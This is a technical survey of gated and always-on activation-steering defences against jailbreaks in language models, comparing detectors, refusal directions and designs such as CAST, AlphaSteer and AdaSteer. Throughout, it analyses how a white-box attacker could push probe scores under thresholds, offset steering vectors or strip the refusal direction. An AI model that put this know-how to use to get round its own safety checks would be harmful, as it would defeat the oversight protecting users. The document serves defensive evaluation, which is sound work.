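# Gated and always-on safety defences under white-box attack: testing whether the detector or the intervention fails

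## What a gated safety defence is and where it can fail

A gated safety defence acts on a language model only when it flags a request as harmful. Its detector scores each request for harm, and its intervention changes the model's behaviour when the score passes a threshold. An always-on defence has no detector and applies its intervention to every request.

Gated defences exist because training alone leaves two kinds of error. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or padding a request so that the model answers it anyway. The same models sometimes refuse a harmless question, such as how to kill the lights in a room, because it sounds dangerous. Pushing a model towards refusal on every request tends to reduce the first kind of error and increase the second. A gate limits the push to requests that the detector has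 flagged.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one such defence in commercial use. Small classifier models screen requests to Claude Fable 5, and when a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 5 answers it instead. Opus 5 is less capable in biology, so it could give less help to someone developing a weapon.

### From prompt to decision

A model first splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). These numbers are the token's activation. The model then works through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component gathers information from the token and those before it, a second component called an MLP processes the result, and the model adds both outputs to the activation it already had. The running total is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues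 (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer's update for the token at position $i$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i).$$

Attention draws on all earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of the prompt carries information about the whole request. A detector can therefore use that activation to score the request before the model generates any text.

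The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and sums the results. In the gated defence that Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, built, the score is

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation after rescaling, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. They fit $w$ and $b$ on prompts already labelled harmful or benign. At run time the probe costs one multiplication of two lists per prompt, so some developers put a probe in front of a slower and more accurate classifier, an arrangement that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) surveys.

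The defence then compares the score with a threshold $\theta$ and runs the intervention only if $p_{\text{harm}} > \theta$. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. One way to choose $\theta$ is to fix an acceptable refusal rate on ordinary traffic and find the threshold that produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, sets each detector it compares to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

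A developer who fears misses more than false alarms sets the limit so that the detector fires more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately lets its classifiers fire on some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in the model's first week. By August, Anthropic had retrained the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own testing.

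### The refusal direction and steering

When the detector fires, the system can return a fixed refusal message (detect-then-refuse), pass the request to another model, or steer the original model. Steering lets the model write the reply but changes its activations as it runs, usually by adding the same list of numbers at chosen layers.

For safety work the list to add is usually the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues obtained with a simple subtraction. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and took the difference:

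$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}}).$$

They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the one vector that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set. Two operations use it. With $\hat{r}$ as the direction scaled to length one and $\alpha$ as the strength of the push,

$$\text{add: } h' = h + \alpha\hat{r} \qquad\qquad \text{remove: } h' = h - (\hat{r}^{\top}h)\,\hat{r}.$$

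In 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses this recipe, but averages over prompts that the model refused and prompts that it did not, instead of harmful and harmless ones. Other results count against the claim that refusal is a *single* direction. *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and finds them geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produces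 much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. One direction is evidently enough to steer with, but it may not capture everything the model uses when it refuses, and an attacker may be able to exploit what it misses.

When the probe fires, Bosco and Srinivasan's defence intervenes by steering, adding a refusal direction throughout the reply. This direction is a different vector from the probe's weights $w$. The weights separate harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but Bosco and Srinivasan report that amplifying them does not control refusal. So a vector that is good for detection can be useless for intervention. The steering strength $\alpha$ also needs its own calibration, because steering too strongly makes the model produce repetitive, broken text.

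Steering has come close to commercial use as a gated intervention. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted in Willison (2026), listed steering vectors among several possible hidden safeguards for requests about developing frontier language models. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic switched to a visible fallback after public criticism of the secrecy.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send it queries. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. For a gated defence, that includes the model's weights, activations and gradients, as well as the probe's weights, the threshold, and the steering direction and its strength. Few real attackers know all this,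 but NIST explains that testing against them shows how a system holds up in the worst case. It also notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences tested against weak attackers, which stronger attackers then broke. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

A useful white-box test lets the attacker read everything but change only the prompt, because no gate can protect a model that the attacker can edit. Someone who runs a private copy of an open model can delete the gate, or can edit the weights so that the model never produces the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues did to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than five dollars of computing. Bosco and Srinivasan set the same limit on their adversary, who may optimise the prompt against the detector but cannot alter the detector or the model.

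The usual white-box attack on a prompt is gradient-based suffix optimisation. The attacker appends text to a harmful request and uses the model's gradients, which measure how changes in the input affect the output, to search for text that makes the model comply. The attack is adaptive if the search also optimises against the detector or the steering.

### Four measures

| Measure | Definition | Example |
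|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attacked harmful requests that get an answer judged harmful | 12 harmful answers to 100 attacked requests: 12% |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses | 9 refusals of 100 harmless requests: 9% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless requests on which the detector fires | The detector fires on 4 of the same 100: 4% |
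| Firing rate | Share of a given set of prompts on which the detector triggers the intervention | The detector fires on 95 of 100 attacked requests: 95% |

The false-positive rate is the detector's firing rate on harmless prompts. It can differ from the over-refusal rate. In the table's example, the model refuses nine harmless requests but the detector fires on only four, so at least five refusals come from the model's own training. The false-positive rate can also be the higher of the two, when the detector fires on harmless requests but the steering is too weak to produce a refusal.

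Measuring attack success requires a judge, either a person or another model, to read the answer. Searching for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes less work, but Arditi and colleagues point out that it doesn't test whether a reply is coherent or contains anything harmful. Incoherence is a serious problem with steering, because strong steering can turn a reply into gibberish with no apology in it. A coherence screen, which checks that the output is readable, keeps such replies from counting as successful attacks or as refusals.

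### Three ways to fail

An attack success rate on its own does not identify the part that failed. Let $f$ be the firing rate on attacked requests, $m$ the share of missed requests that get a harmful answer, and $d$ the share of detected requests that get one. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = (1-f)\,m + f\,d.$$

Two hypothetical defences each face 100 attacked requests. The first fires on 80 and stops all of them, but the model answers the other 20 harmfully. The second fires on all 100, but the model still answers 20 harmfully. Both have an attack success rate of 20%, but the first needs a better detector and the second needs a better intervention.

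**The detector misses the input.** The intervention then never runs, so only the model's own refusal training can stop it from answering. Bosco and Srinivasan accept this as a limit of any defence that detects before it acts. Anthropic also acknowledges that its deployed classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can trick them with unusual prompts.

**The detector fires and the answer is still harmful.** Whether this can happen depends on the intervention. A fixed refusal message prevents it, because the model generates nothing. With a fallback model, the harm depends on what that weaker model can do and which requests it refuses. Steering is the most exposed of the three, because the model keeps generating from the attacker's text, and the defence adds a vector of known size and direction to activations that the text also influences. A white-box attacker can search for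 a suffix that offsets the vector, though the definition of steering doesn't determine whether one exists.

**If the detector and the intervention rely on the same signal, one attack can defeat both.** Suppose a defence measures the refusal direction to detect harmful prompts and adds more of it to make the model refuse. Arditi and colleagues ran an experiment that shows the danger, although they were not testing a gated defence. They gave Qwen 1.8B Chat 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unedited, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the refusal direction was strong in the unedited and random-suffix versions, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless instructions. A detector reading that direction at that position would probably have passed these prompts as safe, even though the suffix was meant only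 to overcome the model's refusal. Even if something else triggered the intervention, it would be adding to a weaker refusal signal. The evidence is thin, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from one small model and one suffix.

A designer can try to avoid this by giving the two parts different signals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found two candidate signals in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group mainly by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, after the template markers that close the user's turn, they group mainly by whether the model will refuse. The directions computed at the two positions are nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 on Llama 2 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated).

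The models were asked whether a given request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, to check that the two directions have different effects. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction shifted the answer towards "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is a refusal word but also the correct answer. The test is useful because the two directions lead to different answers, whereas in an ordinary conversation both produce refusals.

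Keeping the harm signal separate from the refusal signal helps against some attacks but not others. In the successful jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues examined, adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harm signal in some cases stayed high, so a detector reading it could still have fired. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal too, even though none of the attackers was trying to change it. A white-box attacker who knows that the detector reads the harm signal can target both signals instead of only the refusal signal.

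It is uncertain how much an attacker gains from having the intervention as a second target. In a detect-then-refuse defence, a request that triggers the detector has already failed. With steering, the model keeps writing after the detector triggers, so an attacker who cannot avoid the detector may still be able to defeat the intervention.

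## How detectors are connected to interventions

How much the intervention adds as a second target depends on how the builder connects it to the detector. Most designs change an activation $h$ by adding some multiple of a refusal direction $r$:

$$h' = h + a(h)\,r.$$

The detector sets $a(h)$, which is how strongly the intervention pushes the activation $h$. In a hard gate, $a(h)$ is zero until a score crosses a threshold, then jumps to a fixed strength. In a graded correction, $a(h)$ varies continuously with $h$, so there is no distinct point where the defence switches on.

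### Hard gates

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, puts its threshold on a similarity. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use a condition vector $c$, which captures a class of prompts, and a behaviour vector $v$, which changes what the model does. The rule is

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the similarity exceeds } \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

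Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and sim is cosine similarity. The cosine similarity between $h$ and this projection is $|c^{\top}h| / (\|c\|\,\|h\|)$, so the score measures how much of the activation lies along $c$, in either direction. In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function, which they say makes the gate more predictable.

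Lee and colleagues derived the two vectors from different text. For the harm condition, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They averaged the activations over every token of each prompt and took the direction along which these averages varied most. For refusal, they joined 100 harmless instructions to 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, and averaged the activations over the openings only.

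A search then picks the layer, the threshold and whether the gate fires above or below that threshold. On Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate checks layer 7 and fires when the similarity is below 0.048. With these settings, the model refused 83.3% of 450 unseen harmful requests, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of 500 harmless ones, up from 1.0%. No attack was added to any of these requests.

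To stop CAST from acting, an attacker has to move one number at one layer across the threshold. If CAST still acts, the attacker must offset $\alpha v$ at the layers that receive it. A builder of a health assistant can reverse the comparison so that the gate fires on everything that does *not* match health questions. The attacker then has to make a harmful request resemble a health question to keep the gate from firing.

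Bosco and Srinivasan replace the similarity with the linear probe described above:

$$y' = \begin{cases} y + \alpha\hat{u} & \text{if } p_{\text{harm}} > \theta\\ y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The vector $y$ is what a layer contributes to the residual stream, before the model adds it. In a transformer this is the attention output. In a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, it is the output of the whole block. A refusal direction $\hat{u}$ estimated from these contributions controlled refusal, while one estimated from the residual stream itself produced degenerate text. When Bosco and Srinivasan changed only where they applied the direction, keeping the size of the push fixed, attack success fell by about the same amount in each place. A builder therefore needs to take much more care over where to measure the direction than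 over where to add it.

Both harmful and benign training prompts were wrapped in jailbreak templates so that the probe could not rely on the template alone to detect harm. The attacker has to bring the probe's output $p_{\text{harm}}$ below the threshold $\theta$ or offset the push $\alpha\hat{u}$. The probe's weights and $\hat{u}$ are different vectors, so evading the probe does not automatically cancel the push, and a prompt that cancels the push may still trigger the probe.

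A hard gate applies the intervention at full strength to any harmless request it misclassifies. In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran CAST on two sets of maths problems with three models, and every score fell to zero. They think the gate misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. Lee and colleagues had reported a low rate of false refusals, but they measured it on Alpaca instructions, the same kind of text they used for the harmless side of the condition vector, so it is weak evidence about maths problems. The failure could also be particular to the rival group's setup, but it shows that a misplaced threshold can make a model fail at harmless tasks.

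### AlphaSteer's null-space correction

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It computes the correction from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta P h.$$

$P$ is a matrix that keeps only the part of $h$ lying in directions that harmless prompts barely use. To find these directions, Sheng and colleagues collect the last-token activations of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix $H_b$, and compute the eigenvectors of $H_bH_b^{\top}$. An eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is a direction in which none of the benign activations has any component. These directions make up the null space, and if $\hat{U}$ holds them as columns, then

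$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}, \qquad P h_b \approx 0 \text{ for benign } h_b.$$

The result is approximate because Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero. It also holds only for prompts similar to the ones they sampled. A harmless request of an unfamiliar kind can have a component in the "unused" directions and so be pushed.

The matrix $\Delta$ turns what is left into a refusal. Sheng and colleagues fit it by least squares, with a penalty on large entries, so that $\Delta P h_m \approx r$ for the activations $h_m$ of malicious prompts. Every malicious prompt has the same target $r$, and this simplifies the published solution a good deal. It factorises into $r$ times a single row of weights $w^{\top}$:

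$$\Delta P h = (w^{\top}Ph)\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a(h) = \lambda\,w^{\top}Ph.$$

AlphaSteer's correction always lies along the refusal direction, and a linear score sets its size. In effect, AlphaSteer is a linear probe without a threshold, applied only to the part of the activation that is close to zero for benign prompts.

The attacker has to shrink the score $w^{\top}Ph$. The correction weakens in proportion to the score, so a partial reduction helps the attacker, whereas under a hard gate a lower score gains nothing until it crosses $\theta$. If the score goes below zero, the correction pushes the model away from refusal.

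Mitra (2026) generalises this argument in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*. A defence that detects harmful prompts by comparing their activations with a benign reference will miss any prompt whose activation lies inside that reference, and a learned correction can shrink to zero or point in the wrong direction. Mitra has since reported errors in the evaluation code and no longer stands behind the paper's experiments, so only the theoretical argument remains. That argument does not establish whether an attacker can find text that both produces such an activation and gets a harmful answer.

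### One activation through both designs

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, $h = (x, y)$, and all the benign prompts in the sample lie on the horizontal axis, so the vertical axis is the null space. Suppose also that the model refuses when $x$ is above 2.5, the full refusal push is $r = (4, 0)$, and a typical jailbreak prompt is at $(1, 2)$.

The hard gate fires when $y > 1$ and adds $r$. For AlphaSteer, with $\lambda = 1$ and no penalty in the fit,

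$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta P h = (2y,\,0).$$

The matrix $\Delta$ maps the typical jailbreak's null-space part, $(0, 2)$, to exactly $(4, 0)$. Both designs therefore have the same effect on the typical jailbreak, but they differ on other activations.

| Activation | Hard gate | Null-space correction |
|---|---|---|
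| Harmless prompt, (1, 0.1) | Does not fire; $x$ stays 1; answers | Adds 0.2; $x$ = 1.2; answers |
| Typical jailbreak, (1, 2) | Fires; $x$ = 5; refuses | Adds 4; $x$ = 5; refuses |
| Jailbreak with a low score, (1, 0.9) | Does not fire; $x$ stays 1; answers | Adds 1.8; $x$ = 2.8; refuses |
| Jailbreak further from refusal, (−1, 1.2) | Fires; $x$ = 3; refuses | Adds 2.4; $x$ = 1.4; answers |
| Jailbreak further still, (−2, 1.2) | Fires; $x$ = 2; answers | Adds 2.4; $x$ = 0.4; answers |

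At $(1, 0.9)$ the attacker is just below the hard gate's threshold, so the gate applies no push, while the graded correction still pushes enough to produce a refusal. At $(-1, 1.2)$ the hard gate does better, because a score just above the threshold gets the full push. Neither design is safer for every activation. In the last row, the hard gate's detector clearly worked and its intervention failed. The null-space correction also failed there, but it applied only 60% of the usual push, and it is hard to say whether that counts as a detection.

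### Other graded corrections

**AdaSteer** scores each prompt on two scales. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, a different group from the Zhao and colleagues who separated the harm signal from the refusal signal, start from $\mu$, the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answered. The rejection direction $d_R$ runs from $\mu$ to the average for harmful prompts that the model refused. The second direction, $d_H$, runs from $\mu$ to the average for benign prompts that it answered. The defence measures where an input lies along each direction and turns the positions into two strengths:

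$$\lambda_r = w_r\,(h-\mu)^{\top}d_R + b_r, \qquad \lambda_c = w_c\,(h-\mu)^{\top}d_H + b_c,$$

$$h' = h + \lambda_r v_R + \lambda_c v_H.$$

To fit the first line, they took harmful prompts that the model had answered, increased the steering strength until it refused, and recorded the strength each prompt needed. Prompts further from refusal needed stronger steering. They fitted the second line the same way, using benign prompts that the model had wrongly refused and recording the strength each needed before the model answered.

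The rejection vector $v_R$ is $d_R$ itself, and the compliance vector is $v_H = (d_R^{\top}d_H)\,d_R$, which lies along the same line. The two terms are therefore one push along $d_R$, of size

$$a(h) = \lambda_r + (d_R^{\top}d_H)\,\lambda_c,$$

in which the second part is meant to cancel the first when a prompt is harmless.

This design should hinder an attack that only suppresses refusal, because moving the activation away from refusal increases $\lambda_r$. An attacker would do better to target $\lambda_c$ by making a harmful request look like a benign one that the model would answer. The compliance term then grows and cancels the rejection term.

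**A learned steering field** lets the direction vary as well as the strength. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, train a small neural network $f$ that assigns one number to every activation, high for activations that lead to refusal and lower elsewhere. Its gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction in which that number rises fastest. The defence takes $K$ small steps uphill:

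$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f\big(h^{(k)}\big), \qquad k = 0,\dots,K-1.$$

One part of the training penalises $\|\nabla f\|^2$ on benign activations, so that $f$ is nearly flat there and the steps barely change them. Another part rewards a steep slope around jailbroken activations. Chen and colleagues simulate these jailbroken activations instead of collecting them from real jailbreaks. They take activations from harmful requests that the model refused and shift them along directions that the training searches for, favouring directions that the current field corrects poorly.

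An attacker looks for an activation where the landscape is flat but the model still gives a harmful answer. This activation need not be near those of benign prompts, since the network could also be flat in a region that the training never reached. The attacker can also look for an activation that is too far from the refusal region to reach it in $K$ steps. The training holds the slope to about 1 at most, so those steps can move an activation by at most roughly $K\eta$.

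An intervention that is nearly flat on benign activations can still make the model refuse harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a set of questions near the boundary between safe and harmful, Chen and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 7.4% with no defence, 16.6% with their field and 24.4% with AlphaSteer. On XSTest, another set of safe questions that sound dangerous, Sheng and colleagues had found that AlphaSteer only lowered Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 92.4% to 91.2%. The models and questions differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the protection for harmless prompts weakens close to the boundary.

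**A soft gate** keeps the detector and the steering as separate components but drops the threshold. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, place a logistic classifier $g$ at each steered layer and use its output, between 0 and 1, to mix the original activation with the steered one:

$$h' = \big(1-g(h)\big)\,h + g(h)\,T(h).$$

$T$ can be any steering method, so a builder can replace it without retraining $g$. The main application is reducing toxic text, not stopping jailbreaks, but the same connection would work for refusal. An attacker can either lower $g$, where every reduction helps somewhat, or find a prompt on which $T$ fails even at full strength.

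Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues object that the number of parameters AlphaSteer has to learn grows with the square of the activation's length, which makes overfitting more likely when data are scarce. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that is about 17 million parameters. The factorisation above weakens the objection, because with a single target $r$ the fitted matrix has only one free row of weights.

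### Removing a jailbreak component

Vision-language models, which read images as well as text, allow a different kind of detector because the defence can run the same request without its image. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li et al., 2026) reports that adding even a blank image to harmful text raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28 percentage points on one dataset. The paper's defence, JRS-Rem, measures how far the image has moved the activation towards a jailbreak and removes that movement.

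The direction $d$, scaled to length one, runs from the average activation on refused harmful inputs to the average on successful jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues estimate it from 50 examples of each. At each layer, the defence compares the activation for the full input with the activation for the text alone:

$$\delta = h_{\text{image+text}} - h_{\text{text}}, \qquad s = \delta^{\top}d,$$

$$h' = h - s\,d \quad\text{if}\quad \frac{s}{\|\delta\|} > \tau = 0.2.$$

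The ratio $s/\|\delta\|$ is the share of the image's effect that points towards a jailbreak. It tended to be above 0.3 for jailbreaks and below 0.1 for benign inputs, so Wei and colleagues set the threshold between them. They correct an input only when its ratio exceeds the threshold, and the size of the correction depends on the shift $s$, so a false alarm on an input with a small shift does little damage.

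An attacker can avoid the trigger by reducing $s$ or, because the test uses a ratio, by increasing the rest of the image's effect. If $s$ is 3 and the total shift is 10, the ratio is 0.3 and the defence acts. If the total grows to 20 while $s$ stays at 3, the ratio falls to 0.15 and the defence leaves the whole jailbreak component in place.

The correction is also limited when the trigger works. Subtracting $s\,d$ returns the activation's position along $d$ to exactly where it was for the text alone, so if the model would have answered the text without the image, it still answers after the correction. A text-only jailbreak has no image shift to remove, and Wei and colleagues say the method does not defend against one.

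### Detect-then-refuse

The simplest connection leaves the activations alone and replaces the reply. For a prompt $q$ and a model $M$,

$$\text{reply} = \begin{cases}\text{fixed refusal message} & \text{if } p_{\text{harm}}(q) > \theta\\ M(q) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An attacker has to get the detector's score below $\theta$ with a request that the undefended model will still answer. The attacker has no steering vector to offset, and the builder has no direction to estimate or strength to calibrate.

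Bosco and Srinivasan compared their steering gate with a baseline of this design that used the same detector, and the two performed equally well. They conclude that steering itself added no protection, and they present their gate as a test of whether the refusal direction works across architectures. A builder who steers after a hard gate therefore needs a reason other than safety, such as a milder response to harmless requests that set off the detector.

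### Deciding per prompt or per token

A language model computes new activations for every token it generates, so a defence can run its detector once, after the model has processed the prompt, or repeatedly during the reply. Published designs differ in when they compute the detector's score and in how long the resulting decision to intervene or not stays in effect.

| Design | When it computes the score | How long the intervention lasts |
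|---|---|---|
| Bosco and Srinivasan's gate | Once, on the prompt | The whole reply |
| AdaSteer | Once, on the prompt | Every token position, at all layers |
| JRS-Rem | At the first step of the reply | That step only |
| CAST | On the prompt or during the reply | All later steps, once triggered |
| Soft gate | At every token and steered layer | That token only |

A defence that checks only the prompt misses requests that read as harmless but lead the model into a harmful reply, and it has no later chance to act. Checking every token gives it that chance, but Mitra points out that this catches only activations that drift out of the benign region. If the attacker makes the context look benign from the start and the activations stay that way, repeating the same check doesn't help.

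Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly fires on 0.1% of harmless tokens, the errors are independent, and one alarm switches steering on for the rest of the reply. Over 500 tokens, the chance of at least one alarm is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. Errors on neighbouring tokens are likely to cluster, which would lower this figure, but a threshold suited to whole prompts would still be too loose for single tokens.

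Bosco and Srinivasan decided against per-token checks because the tokens a model generates after a flagged prompt also score as harmful, so the gate would keep triggering and push replies towards refusal. The soft gate avoids a lasting error because each token gets its own value. However, nobody has labelled which individual tokens make a text toxic, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the gate's classifier on activations averaged over a whole text, even though they then apply it to one token at a time.

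### When the detector and the intervention are one function

With a hard gate, the logged score shows whether the attacker evaded the detector or overcame the intervention. In AlphaSteer, the score is also the size of the intervention. An attacker who lowers $w^{\top}Ph$ makes the prompt look less malicious and weakens the intervention at the same time, so no measurement could separate the two effects.

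Chen and colleagues' attack on their own steering field searches for a suffix that makes a harmful completion likely and also makes $\|\nabla f\|^2$ small at the attacked prompt. A small gradient means that the field has not detected the activation as jailbroken and will hardly move it. The defence has no separate detector, so the attack needs no extra term to evade one.

The formula for attack success in the previous section therefore doesn't apply directly to a graded correction, which has no firing rate $f$. A tester could count any push above half the usual size as a detection, but the result would depend on that cut-off and could mislead. In the worked example, the null-space correction gives $(1, 0.9)$ 45% of the usual push and the model refuses, so the tester would record a miss even though the defence succeeded. The correction gives $(-1, 1.2)$ 60% of the usual push and the model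 answers. The tester would record a detection followed by a failed intervention, although the full push would have produced a refusal.

By measuring the size of the correction on each attacked prompt, a tester can still distinguish a correction that was too small from one that reached its usual size but was not enough. The attacker causes the first by lowering $a(h)$ and the second by moving the activation further from refusal. The measurement is harder to interpret with a soft gate, because each layer's classifier reads activations that earlier layers have already steered. A low value in a late layer can mean either that the attacker fooled the classifier or that the earlier steering worked.

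## Choosing between a gated and an always-on defence

A builder with a working intervention must still decide whether to put a detector in front of it. The detector prevents the intervention from being applied to harmless requests, but also to any attack the detector misses. For a hard gate, one formula describes both effects.

### The trade-off in one formula

Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the detector fires on prompt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a tester runs the model on $x$ twice, once with the intervention and once without. $H_{\text{on}}(x)$ is 1 if the answer with the intervention is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and $H_{\text{off}}(x)$ records the same for the answer without it. The detector decides which of the two answers the user gets, so over a set of attacked requests

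$$\text{ASR}_{\text{gated}} = \mathbb{E}\big[g\,H_{\text{on}} + (1-g)\,H_{\text{off}}\big], \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{always}} = \mathbb{E}\big[H_{\text{on}}\big],$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set. This is the formula given earlier with $f$, $m$ and $d$, written out prompt by prompt. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{gated}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{always}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-g)(H_{\text{off}} - H_{\text{on}})\big].$$

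The gated and always-on defences can differ in attack success only on requests the detector misses, because $1-g$ is zero whenever the detector fires. A missed request raises the gated defence's attack success relative to the always-on defence's if the intervention would have prevented a harmful answer, and lowers it if the intervention would have turned a safe answer into a harmful one. It has no effect if the answer would have been equally harmful with or without the intervention.

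If the intervention never causes a harmful answer, a gated defence can at best match the always-on version. Any suffix that gets a harmful answer despite the intervention would also get one without it, so it defeats the gated defence whether or not the detector fires. This limit holds even if the attacker searches for a separate suffix against each defence. The two defences perform equally when the detector misses only requests on which the intervention makes no difference.

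Over-refusal (OR) has the same form. With $R_{\text{on}}$ and $R_{\text{off}}$ recording whether the model refuses a harmless request,

$$\text{OR}_{\text{always}} - \text{OR}_{\text{gated}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-g)(R_{\text{on}} - R_{\text{off}})\big].$$

Suppose the detector misses 10 of 100 attacked requests, and the model answers 8 of those 10 harmfully without the intervention but only 1 with it. Gating then raises attack success by 7 percentage points compared with an always-on defence. Suppose also that the detector does not flag 95 of 100 harmless requests, and that the model would answer 60 of those 95 without the intervention but refuse them with it. Gating then lowers over-refusal by 60 percentage points.

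### Steering with and without a detector

Bosco and Srinivasan tested their steering defence both gated and always-on, using the same direction and strength. The table shows their results under prefix injection, a jailbreak that dictates how the reply begins. They measured over-refusal on the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are safe.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, gated or always on | Over-refusal, gated | Over-refusal, always on |
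|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 98.0% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 69.0% |

The gated and always-on versions have the same attack success because the detector fired on every attacked prompt, so both steered every time. The detector never fired on the harmless questions, and over-refusal stayed at the undefended model's rate. It also never fired on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where Falcon-Mamba's accuracy was 47.8% with and without the gate. Because the steering never ran on MMLU, that result doesn't show that steering leaves knowledge intact.

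Always-on steering can lower attack success by making the model refuse harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. On Zamba2-7B, which combines attention with state-space layers, steering the attention output on every prompt cut attack success from 31.7% to 0.0%, but the model also refused 99.0% of harmless questions. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the improvement came largely from refusing everything. When a detector decided whether to steer, attack success was still 0.0%, and the model refused 3.0% of harmless questions.

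These comparisons probably exaggerate the drawbacks of an always-on defence, because they use the steering strength chosen for the gate. A builder who steered every prompt would want a lower strength. In a separate run on Llama-3.1-8B, a quarter of that strength cut prefix-injection success from 26.0% to 7.0%, and half cut it to 2.0%. Bosco and Srinivasan don't report how many harmless questions the model refuses under always-on steering at those strengths. There is less room to reduce the strength on Mistral-7B, where half strength lowered attack success only from 97.0% to 88.0%.

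A smaller experiment on Falcon-Mamba shows more of the trade-off between attack success and over-refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan steered one component of the layer output on every prompt and gradually increased the strength, using 40 harmful prompts. Attack success first fell from 100.0% to 77.5%, while over-refusal rose from 13.3% to 20.0%. At the strongest setting that still produced readable text, attack success was 17.5% and over-refusal was 43.3%. That over-refusal is about half of what the table shows for the model, but it is still high.

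Bosco and Srinivasan call XSTest a weak test of the gate because they had trained the detector not to fire on questions like those in it. They also tested the gate on OR-Bench-hard, a more difficult set of harmless questions, where the undefended model refused 32.5% and the gated model refused 46.3%.

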